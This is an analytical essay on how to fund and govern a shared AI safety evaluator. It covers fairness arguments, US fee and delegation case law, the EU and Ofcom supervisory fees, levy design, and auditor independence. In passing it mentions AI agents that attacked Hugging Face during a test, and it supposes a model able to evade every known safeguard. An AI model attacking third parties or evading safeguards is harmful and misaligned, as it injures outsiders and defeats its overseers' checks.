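A levy can pass the cost-benefit test and still take money from a firm that does not want the service. Suppose the law makes four frontier developers each pay $5 million a year towards a shared evaluator. Three don't mind. The fourth has a large testing team and says the evaluator will never find anything its own staff would miss. Philosophers disagree about whether that firm owes the money. Courts have mostly asked what the money pays for and who decides the amount.

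### Does a benefit create a debt?

In the 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls turned this into a principle of fairness, which he applied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) only where the scheme is just and the person has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers.

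Under Hart's test, the fourth developer owes a share if it has gained from the evaluator's work. Under Rawls's, it must also have accepted the gain. Acceptance is easier for an outsider to establish than gain. A developer that runs the evaluator's published tests, or tells customers that its model passed them, is accepting the benefit, whatever it says the benefit is worth.

Firms receive some benefits whether or not they want them. A developer can ignore a published test, but it still benefits from greater public confidence when the evaluator stops a rival from releasing a dangerous model. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons argued that a person who receives such a benefit accepts it only if they take it knowingly and think it worth the price. On his view, a developer that sincerely considers the evaluator useless would owe nothing.

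In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and assign each adult one day a year to run it. You have enjoyed the music and stories through your window, but Nozick thinks you may refuse when your day comes. A year of listening may be worth less to you than the day you would lose, and even if it is worth more, you never agreed to the exchange. By his reasoning, an unwilling firm could refuse to pay even if it were lying about how much it gains.

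George Klosko replies in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that entertainment is the wrong example. People need some goods, such as defence against attack and basic law and order, whatever else they want from life. Klosko thinks we can presume that everyone benefits from these goods, so a person may owe a share without having accepted them. The good must also be worth its cost to those who receive it, and the scheme must divide the burdens fairly. He extends the argument to less essential services if the essential ones depend on them.

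Protection from an engineered epidemic or an attack on the power grid would plausibly qualify as such a good. Shared evaluation is only a means to that protection, so Klosko's argument needs evidence that the protection depends on the evaluator. People rather than companies need this protection, and the fourth developer's employees and shareholders need it only as much as everyone else does. Klosko's argument therefore supports taxing the public for a safety body better than it supports charging four firms.

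David Schmidtz, in *The Limits of Government* (1991), asks whether the public goods argument justifies force at all. People may refuse to pay because they fear that others won't, because they hope to free ride, or because they don't want the good. Pledges that are refunded if too few others contribute remove the fear without forcing anyone. Compulsion stops free riding, but it also forces people who don't want the good to pay for other people's projects, and the levy can't be justified to them as being for their own benefit.

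If the fourth developer's claim is true, I think none of these arguments gives a good reason to charge it for benefits received.

 They work better against a developer that uses the evaluator's findings while calling them worthless.

### Paying for the danger one creates

A developer's models may endanger people who never bought them, which is a reason to charge the developer whether or not it benefits. A company that stores explosives near a town can't refuse to pay for inspections just because it learns nothing from them. The inspections protect the neighbours from a danger the company created. Likewise, Hugging Face had no part in the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked it in July 2026.

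Nozick is much less help to the developer here. In the same book, he argues that a community may forbid activities that put others at too much risk, provided it compensates the people the ban disadvantages. If a community may forbid a risky release, then presumably it may also allow the release on condition that the developer pays for safety checks.

The two grounds can produce very different bills. Suppose the fourth developer's models create 40% of the danger that the $20 million evaluator exists to find. The developer would owe nothing if charged by benefit, assuming its claim is true, but $8 million if charged by danger, which is $3 million more than an equal share.

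A developer's claim to be harmless is also easier to check than a claim to gain nothing, because the evaluator can test the developer's model. The test costs money, so even a harmless developer might have to pay for one, but it would then have a fair argument for a lower charge.

This ground justifies charging a firm only for danger it helps create. It supports making a developer pay for tests of its own models and share the cost of developing the testing methods. It doesn't support charging a company that makes only image generators for research into models that help design viruses.

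A developer might also object that it already has to compensate its victims, so a levy would charge it twice. This objection is reasonable for small accidents, but for very large ones, liability is limited by what the developer can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it can cover at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the accident.

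### When a levy pays for speech

American constitutional law doesn't generally require a levy to benefit each payer. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), an operator challenged annual fees that Congress imposed on pipeline operators to fund federal safety programmes. It argued that the fees exceeded any benefit to it and were really a tax, which Congress could not leave the Secretary of Transportation to set. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees. It held that Congress may delegate its taxing power on the same terms as any other power, so it didn't matter whether the fees were a tax. Congress had specified what the money was for and capped the total at 105% of the programmes' appropriations.

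The law should explicitly authorize charging firms for more than they receive. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court read a general law on agency fees as allowing charges only for the value to the recipient. A safety office that relied on a vague power to charge fees could face the same restriction.

Objectors have had more success under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people pay for speech they disagree with. The table gives the four main cases.

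| Case | Payment | Objection | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997) | Assessments on California peach, plum and nectarine businesses, partly for joint advertising | They disagreed with the advertising | Lawful, 5–4 |
| *United States v. United Foods* (2001) | Up to one cent per pound of mushrooms, mostly for advertising | The company wanted to promote its own mushrooms as better than others | Unlawful, 6–3 |
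| *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) | $1 per head of cattle, largely for beef promotion | Generic advertising undermined producers who sold premium beef | Lawful, 6–3 |
| *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018) | $44.58 a month from an Illinois state employee who hadn't joined the union | He opposed the union's positions in bargaining with the state | Unlawful, 5–4 |

The fruit and mushroom campaigns were much alike, but the fruit businesses also operated under rules that replaced part of the competition among them, and the Court treated their advertising as one piece of that wider regulation. Mushroom growers competed freely, and their levy did little except pay for advertising. A levy is therefore legally safer if the publications it funds support a larger regulatory programme than if they are nearly all it pays for.

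In the beef case, the Court held that the advertising was the government's own speech, which taxpayers have no general right to refuse to fund. The Secretary of Agriculture had the final say over every word. The Court left open whether advertisements might be unlawful if they appeared to come from the objecting producers. A safety body funded by a levy would do well to publish in its own name rather than on behalf of "the AI industry".

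Of the four, *Janus* is the most unfavorable to the public goods argument. The union said that non-members would free ride on its bargaining if they didn't pay. Mark Janus answered, as Schmidtz's honest holdout might, that he was more like someone kidnapped for a voyage than a passenger avoiding the fare. The Court held that preventing free riding was not a strong enough reason to override his objection. It also pointed out that many private groups lobby for policies that benefit outsiders without anyone thinking the outsiders must therefore pay.

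But bargaining with a government over public spending is inherently political, and much of a safety body's work isn't. An older case, *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990), may be a closer guide. It let a state make lawyers pay for regulating their profession and improving legal services, but not for campaigns on matters such as gun control or nuclear weapons. A levy should therefore not fund advocacy, though voluntary subscriptions could.

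None of these cases involved technical standards. Testing a model, certifying auditors and helping during an incident are mostly conduct, although the resulting reports are speech. A published standard is speech too, but when the law requires firms to follow it, making them pay for it resembles the fruit scheme. American companies, for example, must fund accounting standards that the law requires them to follow.

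New York's assessment also looks fairly secure on this point. It pays a state department to administer a statute, and the department writes the annual report on incidents itself. A law that ordered every developer to fund the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be much more vulnerable if the Authority stayed private and its standards optional. A developer that thought the dangers were exaggerated could say it was being forced to fund its opponents in a political argument.

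Government control would weaken that objection. But if a cabinet secretary could change every word of an evaluator's reports, as with the beef advertisements, the evaluator might be unable to criticise a model that the government itself used. An agency could instead approve the standards before they bind anyone, as part of a regulatory scheme. That seems a better compromise than giving officials control over test results.

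### Private bodies with public powers

A firm can also object to someone other than the legislature setting or collecting the charge. *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) shows the legal risk for an industry that wants to govern itself. Congress taxed coal at 15% but refunded nine tenths of the tax to producers that accepted an industry code. Under the code, the largest producers and the miners could agree on wages and hours that bound everyone else. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not give some companies such power over their competitors. By the same reasoning, a legislature could not give three developers the power to set a binding charge for the fourth.

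A private body may still help to run a levy if a government agency stays in charge. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned charges that telecommunications companies must pay to subsidise service for poor households, rural hospitals, schools and libraries. By 2025 the rate exceeded a third of the revenue it applied to. A private company estimates the programme's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate.

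The challengers argued that Congress had given the FCC too much freedom to tax, and that the FCC had passed that power to the company. TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA* reports that the Court rejected both arguments by 6 votes to 3. Congress had told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for defined services, which the majority read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The majority didn't require a fixed cap on the rate. The company could only advise, because the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and made the final decision on its figures.

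Lawsuits over horseracing regulation have tested how much of that supervision is necessary. In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Authority divides its costs among the states that hold races, and racing businesses pay if a state's racing commission doesn't. Horsemen's groups and several states sued, arguing that Congress had given government power to a private organisation.

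They won at first. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2022 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had too little control over the Authority's rules. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or change those rules, as Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan recounted in the court's 2024 opinion. According to Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, both the Fifth Circuit and the Sixth, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, accepted the FTC's expanded power over the rules but disagreed with each other about enforcement.

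After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider, but they still disagreed with each other. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports that the Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025 because the Authority is "subordinate to" the FTC. The Fifth Circuit (2026) concluded in June that the new precedent didn't affect its earlier decision. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains that the court struck down the enforcement provision because the Authority used executive power without adequate federal oversight.

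Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* lists subpoenas, searches, suspensions and fines among the disputed powers. When it was published, the Eighth Circuit had not yet issued its new opinion and the law remained in force, though an injunction protected Louisiana. The update described Supreme Court review of the case as likely because the appeals courts had already split.

Money has been a smaller but relevant part of this dispute. One group of challengers argued in its *Petition for Writ* (2024) that the Fifth Circuit had let the Authority decide how much to charge, whereas other courts had allowed private bodies only to collect charges. This is a party's argument, not a holding. Still, anyone drafting an AI levy could avoid the question by having an agency approve the budget and the charge before any bill goes out. The agency should also issue the fines, at least until the Supreme Court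 settles the disagreement over enforcement.

Securities firms generally have to belong to FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed standards body, and pay its fees. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a firm facing expulsion argued that a private body could not put it out of business without government review. A federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC could review the decision. If an AI standards body could exclude a developer from the market for failing a test or not paying its dues, it would probably need a similar safeguard.

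Making the body part of the government raises different objections. *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the audit overseer that public companies fund through a compulsory fee. A small Nevada accounting firm under investigation objected that the President had too little control over the overseer's board. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that two layers of protection from removal were too many. It struck down the limit on the SEC's power to remove board members but left the board and its fee in place.

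A private organisation may still be subject to these rules on appointment and removal. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the horseracing Authority's directors hold enough federal power to count as government officers, so the President, a department head or a court should have appointed them. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because it considered the Authority private. An AI body whose founders choose its directors would be open to both challenges. Letting a federal department appoint and dismiss the directors and overrule their decisions could reduce the risk, but the developers would then give up much of the control that made a private body attractive to them.

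### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The European Union already charges technology companies for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission oversees online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their duties include assessing risks, commissioning independent audits and paying an annual supervisory fee, as Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how to divide the bill:

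1. The Commission estimates next year's supervision costs and divides them among the services according to their number of users and how many days of the year the rules applied to them.
2. It limits each provider's total to 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. If the provider belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the group's profit counts.
3. It spreads any resulting shortfall over the providers that are still below their limits.

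For example, three equally large services would each owe €10 million towards a cost of €30 million. If one belongs to a group with a profit of €8 billion, it pays only €4 million. The other two then pay €13 million each, provided their profits are high enough. CCIA (2023), an association of technology companies, had asked the Commission not to make services cover one another's shortfalls in this way.

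Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees, saying the method was flawed and produced disproportionate charges (Insurance Journal, 2025). The sums were small for companies of their size. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (Brussels Signal, 2025). That is about a fifth of the €58.2 million the Commission charged all providers that year (Euronews, 2025).

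One of TikTok's complaints was that the Commission should have relied on the user numbers that providers reported. The Commission had instead used estimates from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, because providers counted users in different ways and some claimed confidentiality. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that a common method was reasonable. The relevant measure was each service's size relative to the others, and the Commission had grounds to doubt that the providers' own figures were comparable.

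On 10 September 2025 the court annulled the decisions setting the fees for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram because the Commission had attached the method to each company's bill. The Act required the Commission to set out the method in a delegated act, a type of general rule to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The court did not rule on TikTok's other complaints, including those about the profit limit.

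The companies didn't get their money back immediately. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the judges found no error in the obligation to pay and kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. An immediate refund could have left the Commission without money for supervision. When a levy depends on a technical measurement, the rule itself should therefore set out the method, and the law should specify what happens to the money if a court finds a mistake.

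Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* records that the Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025. The TikTok judgment is also under appeal. The judgments aren't final while the appeals continue, so the 12 months don't begin. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven cases about the fee that were pending at the end of March 2026. By then, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the adult site Stripchat had joined Meta and TikTok in challenging the fee for one or more years. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newer cases challenge both the use of group-wide profits and the way the Commission counts users.

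Despite the litigation, every provider paid its 2025 fee on time, for a total of €54.8 million. The litigation has taken up the Commission's time and created uncertainty, but it has not so far reduced the Commission's income. The companies do have one good reason to watch the budget closely. The Commission forecast that the supervision covered by the fee would cost €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, largely because it hired staff later than planned and spent less on operations. It will deduct the surplus of €15.7 million from its estimate for 2027, so the companies have in effect lent it that money without interest.

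Some companies have tried to avoid the rules by disputing that they apply. Peers reports that Amazon and Zalando lost such cases in the General Court and appealed, and that Stripchat lost in October 2026 although the Commission had already removed it from the list. A numerical threshold gives a court something definite to check, though it doesn't prevent these disputes.

The fee may soon apply to ChatGPT, an AI chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) puts ChatGPT's monthly users in the EU at 159 million. The charge depends on how many days of the year a service is covered, so OpenAI's first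 substantial bill would come in 2027.

If OpenAI makes a loss in the year before a fee is due, a limit of 0.05% of its profit would reduce its fee to zero, and more profitable companies would have to cover its share. A limit based on profit protects firms that can't afford to pay, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument that a developer should pay for the danger it creates, since a company can lose money and still release a dangerous model.

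## Setting the levy and governing the body it funds

A law that charges AI developers for a shared safety body needs to set the charge so that developers still pay when they make a loss, and so that the amount bears some relation to the danger each of them creates. It also has to stop the companies that pay from controlling the body's findings.

### Who should pay

Frontier developers are the obvious companies to charge, since they create much of the danger and are cheap to bill. Companies that deploy the models benefit too, but developers can pass part of the charge on to them by raising prices.

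Small developers usually get an exemption, which can discourage them from growing. Suppose developers with revenue above $1 billion owe 0.07% of all their revenue. A company that grows from $990 million to $1.01 billion goes from owing nothing to owing about $700,000, so it has a reason to delay a sale. If the levy applies only to revenue above $1 billion, the company owes $7,000 and has little to gain by staying small. The rate then has to be slightly higher to raise the same total.

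A revenue threshold also misses a developer that has trained a dangerous model but hasn't begun to sell it. The law could instead cover any developer that exceeds either a revenue limit or a limit on training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It should add up revenue and compute across a whole corporate group, or a developer could escape by splitting into smaller companies.

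### What to charge on

Suppose a safety body costs $100 million a year and three developers have revenues of $70 billion, $65 billion and $5 billion. Suppose also that they account for 40%, 40% and 20% of training compute, and that an assessor attributes 50%, 20% and 30% of the danger to them. The table shows what each would pay, in millions of dollars.

| Base | Largest firm | Middle firm | Smallest firm | Smallest firm's bill as a share of its revenue |
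|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.67% |
| Revenue | 50.0 | 46.4 | 3.6 | 0.07% |
| Training compute | 40.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 0.40% |
| Assessed risk | 50.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.60% |

Equal shares are the easiest to check, since the collector only has to count companies. A developer can't lower its bill by selling less or moving revenue around, though two developers could cut their combined bill from $66.7 million to $50 million by merging. Equal shares are also unfair to smaller firms, because the largest firm pays 0.05% of its revenue while the smallest pays 14 times that rate. The bill might also keep a newcomer out of the market.

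Dividing the levy by share of revenue charges every company the same rate, and companies already keep accounts that the collector can inspect. A developer can avoid part of the charge by selling AI inside another product, such as office software, and attributing most of the price to the rest of the product. If the largest firm hid $10 billion this way, it would save $3.8 million, and the middle firm's bill would rise by $3.6 million. The middle firm therefore has a reason to report the practice, unless it does the same. Revenue is also only a rough guide to danger, because a widely sold model may be harmless.

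Training compute tracks danger more closely, since the most capable models generally need the most of it. However, outsiders can verify it only from the records of the developer or its cloud provider, and a developer can reduce it by training more efficiently without making its model any safer. A levy based on compute also doesn't reward developers for taking safety precautions. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes the same criticism of the fee the US government charged nuclear plants for disaster cover, which was a fixed rate multiplied by each plant's maximum power output. The fee gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

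*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests basing the levy on capital spending on AI instead. At the suggested rate of 0.05%, the leading companies of mid-2025 would each have paid about $10 million to $50 million. The amount would grow automatically as companies built more data centres. But a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own, so it could train an equally powerful model and pay much less.

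Assessed risk is the base that best fits the argument for charging developers, and the only one that rewards a developer for making its models safer. It is also the easiest to dispute. In the example, each percentage point of risk that the assessor moves from one firm to another moves $1 million a year of the levy with it, so developers would have a strong reason to lobby the assessor and hide faults from it.

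Basing the levy on both revenue and assessed risk limits the damage from assessment errors. If revenue determines $80 million of the budget and assessed risk determines $20 million, the three firms pay $50 million, $41.1 million and $8.9 million. Safety still affects each firm's bill, but an error costs a firm only a fifth as much as it would if assessed risk determined the whole budget.

### Ofcom's online safety fee

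Britain has a levy of this kind in operation. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and some pornographic sites to protect users from illegal and harmful material, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, charges the larger companies for the cost of enforcing it. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) gives the formula:

rate = cost to recover ÷ total qualifying revenue of all the companies that pay

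Qualifying revenue is what a company earns worldwide from the parts of its services that the Act covers. A company pays if that comes to at least £250 million a year, unless it earns less than £10 million from British users. Ofcom considered thresholds from £200 million to £500 million. According to CMS's *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom chose £250 million to keep paperwork down while still charging a reasonable number and range of companies.

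Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Ofcom indicated a rate of 0.02% to 0.03% for the first year. At those rates, a company with qualifying revenue of £10 billion would pay £2 million to £3 million. Ofcom sent the first invoices in October 2026, after fixing the final rate. The three AI developers in the example would pay 0.071%, more than twice the top of Ofcom's range, because so few companies share the cost.

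In the first year, even revenue took work to check. More than 40 companies notified Ofcom that they were liable. Some left out evidence that Ofcom had asked for in its guidance, so it had to send formal demands for information. A company that earns money from both regulated and unregulated services must divide it by a "just and reasonable" method. Mondaq's *Paying The Price Of Online Safety* says the method could rely on pages viewed, time spent, advertising revenue or costs, so two honest accountants could reach quite different figures. Ofcom asks for the calculations and reasoning, and a senior manager has to vouch for the evidence.

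The first year's fees, for April 2026 to March 2027, depend on revenue from 2024. This delay gives the regulator time to check the accounts, but it would work badly for AI, because a developer whose revenue grew from $200 million to $5 billion in two years would still pay a fee based on the $200 million. Charging a provisional amount based on the latest quarter's revenue and correcting it later would reduce the problem.

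Meta is challenging the fee in the High Court, which heard the case in mid-October 2026 and had not ruled by the end of the month. Infobae's *Meta, TikTok y X perdieron en un tribunal de Londres su pelea* (2026) reports Meta's complaints that a handful of companies bear most of Ofcom's costs and that the calculation isn't based on revenue from British services. Ofcom replied that it had followed the wording of the Act.

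The first complaint is weak by itself, because the two AI developers that would pay 96% of the levy also have 96% of the three developers' revenue. The second is stronger. A company with £1 billion of qualifying revenue, £10 million of it from Britain, would owe £200,000 to £300,000, or 2% to 3% of its British revenue, while one that earned slightly less than £10 million there would owe nothing. And if 20 countries each charged AI developers 0.07% of worldwide revenue, the total would be 1.4%, partly for duplicate tests. Countries that charge on worldwide revenue should therefore share the work or give credit for fees paid elsewhere.

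Meta has more at stake than the fee. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, according to The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court*. That maximum is more than 300 times a year's fee at the indicated rate. A company may therefore spend heavily to contest a small fee if the same revenue figure also determines its maximum fine. An AI law could avoid this by defining the revenue used for fees separately from the revenue used for fines.

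Ofcom's fines also show how hard it can be to collect from abroad. LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* reports that by October 2026 companies had paid only two of the 11 fines Ofcom had issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the companies that hadn't paid had blocked British users instead. These were penalties, mostly on firms with much weaker ties to Britain than Meta has, so they don't predict how many companies will pay the fee. New York bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has paid, a rule that is easier to enforce against a company that wants access to that market.

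### Paying with compute, staff or data

A developer might prefer to contribute computing time, engineers or data instead of cash. The safety body needs all of these, and some are hard to buy, but a developer can easily overvalue them.

Suppose the largest developer owes $50 million and offers $20 million of it as computing time at its published price. The developer can provide this time for $6 million by using spare machines. The body would have bought only $12 million worth of computing time. If the body credits the full $20 million, the developer's real cost falls to $36 million, and the body is $8 million short of what it needs for salaries and other expenses.

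The law could limit credits to things the body has asked for, and value them at the lowest price the developer charges any customer or the price of an equivalent from another supplier, whichever is lower. Sometimes there is no equivalent, as when METR needed a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face, which only OpenAI could supply. In such a case the credit should cover the developer's cost of providing the computing. Capping credits at, for instance, a fifth of each bill would protect the body's supply of cash.

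Lending engineers raises a different problem. A developer may pay a specialist $2 million a year, mostly in shares, for work the body could get done for $400,000. Crediting the developer with the smaller sum corrects the price, but the specialist still has a financial interest in the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends that frontier developers occasionally lend engineers to an industry-owned insurer, as nuclear companies have done in similar programmes. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may hold shares in an AI company or later work for one. A borrowed engineer could help build tests for everyone but shouldn't assess a model from her own employer or its close rivals.

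Data has no reliable price, because the developer keeps its copy and nobody else sells the same thing. A company could claim a $5 million credit against its levy for incident records that cost it almost nothing to send. If the body needs these records to protect the public, the law should require developers to hand them over without a credit. The same applies to access to models before release, which a developer could otherwise withhold until it got a discount.

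### Using insurance premiums to pay for research

Trout proposes compulsory insurance, with a charge based on assessed risk. The government would cover developers for disasters too large for private insurers, and developers would pay a fee for every training run above a certain size. The fee would depend on the run's computing power, adjusted for improvements in efficiency, and on how dangerous experts thought models of that size were. Part of the money would go to safety research.

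The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but would pay more if they admitted to greater danger. To get honest answers, Trout uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than people predicted. The idea is that people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so each person expects the opinion he really holds to be more popular than the rest of the group predicts.

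Suppose 100 experts are asked whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 3%. Forty choose 3%, but the typical prediction was that 25 would. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so choosing 3% scores 0.47 and choosing 1% scores −0.22.

Suppose each percentage point in the experts' average estimate adds $50 million to a developer's annual fees. A developer that believes the chance is 3% but reports 1% lowers the average by 0.02 points and saves $1 million. If the survey pays $3 million per point of score, lying costs the developer about $2 million in lost reward, so it does better by being honest. But if five developers agree to lie, each saves $5 million and loses less than $2 million. A member could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, but a few companies that answer the same survey every year may find ways to enforce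 it. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward people who reported it.

Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer then no longer gains directly from understating the danger, but it can now raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating it. The reward has to be large enough to outweigh this temptation too.

A more serious difficulty is that the method rewards opinions that many people share. Suppose one developer privately discovers that its new model can evade every known safeguard. It knows the other experts haven't seen the evidence, so it has no reason to expect "3%" to be surprisingly common. The reward for honesty then disappears when the government most needs the information. Neeman's objection to side bets between firms was similar.

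The survey could therefore be a good way to combine what specialists already know, but it can't replace inspections and compulsory incident reports. Even under Trout's assumptions, a respondent does best by being honest only if it expects enough of the others to be honest too. This is a weaker guarantee than Clarke's tax provides. Trout would make sure most respondents were independent experts, and acknowledges the method needs more testing.

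Quadratic funding would allocate the research money. Suppose a $10 million project would reduce the experts' average estimate by 0.1 percentage points, saving each of five developers $5 million. None of them would pay for it alone, although together they would save $25 million. If each gave $400,000, the formula would set the project's total funding at $10 million, and the insurance fund would add the other $8 million. This fixes one weakness of quadratic funding, the need for a rich sponsor, because the developers' fees have already supplied the matching money.

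However, a premium that pays for research can't also pay victims. If the fund spends most of its income, taxpayers will have to cover much of any large claim. For extinction there would be no claims to pay, so the charge would in effect be a tax on danger, as Trout says. A companion paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that private insurers could support research too. They would have to pool their money to cover such large risks, so they would no longer compete and could share the cost of a public good. Members of an industry-owned pool would still press it to set premiums too low. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that policymakers counter this pressure with strict solvency rules.

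### The charge that safety is a cover for a cartel

Industry funding is more worrying when the companies that provide it also write the rules. On 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a cartel. Two days later, OpenAI announced plans for what became the proposed Standards Authority. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs "guardrails" but objects to a few market leaders deciding what those guardrails are and how fast the technology advances.

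Gomez compares them with the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms a special status without publishing how others could earn it. Those three were still the only firms with that status 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, while being paid by the issuers of those securities. Gomez would prefer the public and government to lead, in consultation with industry, and he objects to loosening antitrust law to let competitors work together on safety, according to Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*.

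Hassabis and other supporters of an industry-funded body reply that nobody else is likely to provide enough money and expertise. Sam Altman argued in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) that the companies should coordinate so that they have "enough time to do this safely". A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Gomez has a commercial interest in weaker rivals, just as the large laboratories have one in rules that suit them, so the rules are better evidence than anybody's motives. Suppose every developer must buy $10 million of tests before releasing a model. That is 0.014% of revenue for a company earning $70 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. A levy based on revenue would not remove this barrier by itself, because the required tests create it. To lower the barrier, the body would have to test small developers'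 models at a discount and pay for the discount from the levy.

Control over thresholds is a subtler barrier. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps decide how safe a model must be also influences when its competitors can release theirs. American companies now have less guidance on when cooperation becomes illegal, because the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. A narrow exemption could let developers share test methods and warnings while still forbidding them to discuss prices or agree on release dates.

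Open accreditation would address much of the concern raised by the comparison with the rating agencies. The criteria for becoming an approved evaluator should be public, any organisation that meets them should qualify, and a rejected applicant should be able to appeal to someone the developers don't employ.

### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Three proposals try to use companies' money without letting a company choose who judges it.

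| Proposal | What companies pay for | What limits their influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) | Audits, through an opt-in fee | A federal clearinghouse accredits auditors and assigns them to audits | Companies can decline to take part |
| Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* | Shared equipment and software for testing | Only money from outside the industry pays for defining "safe" and "tested" | Standards depend on taxpayers or donors |
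| Koivula and Tlaie, writing for Tech Policy Press | Assessments, through a pooled fund | The fund chooses, pays and rotates the assessors | Members may withdraw or press for a smaller fund |

The clearinghouse and the pooled fund both address auditors' dependence on the developers they audit. An auditor who relies on a developer for her next contract has a reason to be lenient, as Arthur Andersen was with Enron. If someone else assigns the work, a harsh report doesn't put her next contract at risk. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Accenture would earn an average of $200 million a year from one developer, twice what the whole safety body in the example would spend.

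Pooling contributions still leaves the industry with influence over the total budget. In a voluntary fund that divides its costs by revenue, the largest of the three developers provides half the money. If it left, the fund would have to halve its work or charge the middle developer $92.9 million instead of $46.4 million. Members that wanted it to stay would have a reason to avoid annoying it. A compulsory levy prevents this, and the fund's method of choosing assessors would work just as well under a levy.

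The Council on Foreign Relations proposal to keep companies' money out of standard-setting addresses the choice of standard, which the other two methods of assigning evaluators don't protect, since even an independent auditor may be applying a weak standard. Excluding that money is sensible where a standard decides whether a product may be sold, and tax funding also avoids some of the First Amendment problems of a levy. But developers also have influence because they supply many of the experts who sit on standards committees, and excluding all of those experts would leave too few people who understand the technology. They should be able to give evidence and comment publicly, while people without a stake in the result take the final vote.

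Money from outside the industry doesn't guarantee independence either. The American Conservative also complains that METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, gets some of its funding from a philanthropic organisation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but a conflict-of-interest rule should cover donors as well as customers.

All three proposals need guaranteed access to models. Council on Foreign Relations authors note that developers currently grant it at their discretion, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. A company that can't choose its evaluator could still obstruct the evaluation by providing a restricted version of the model or too little time with it.

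### Limits on the body

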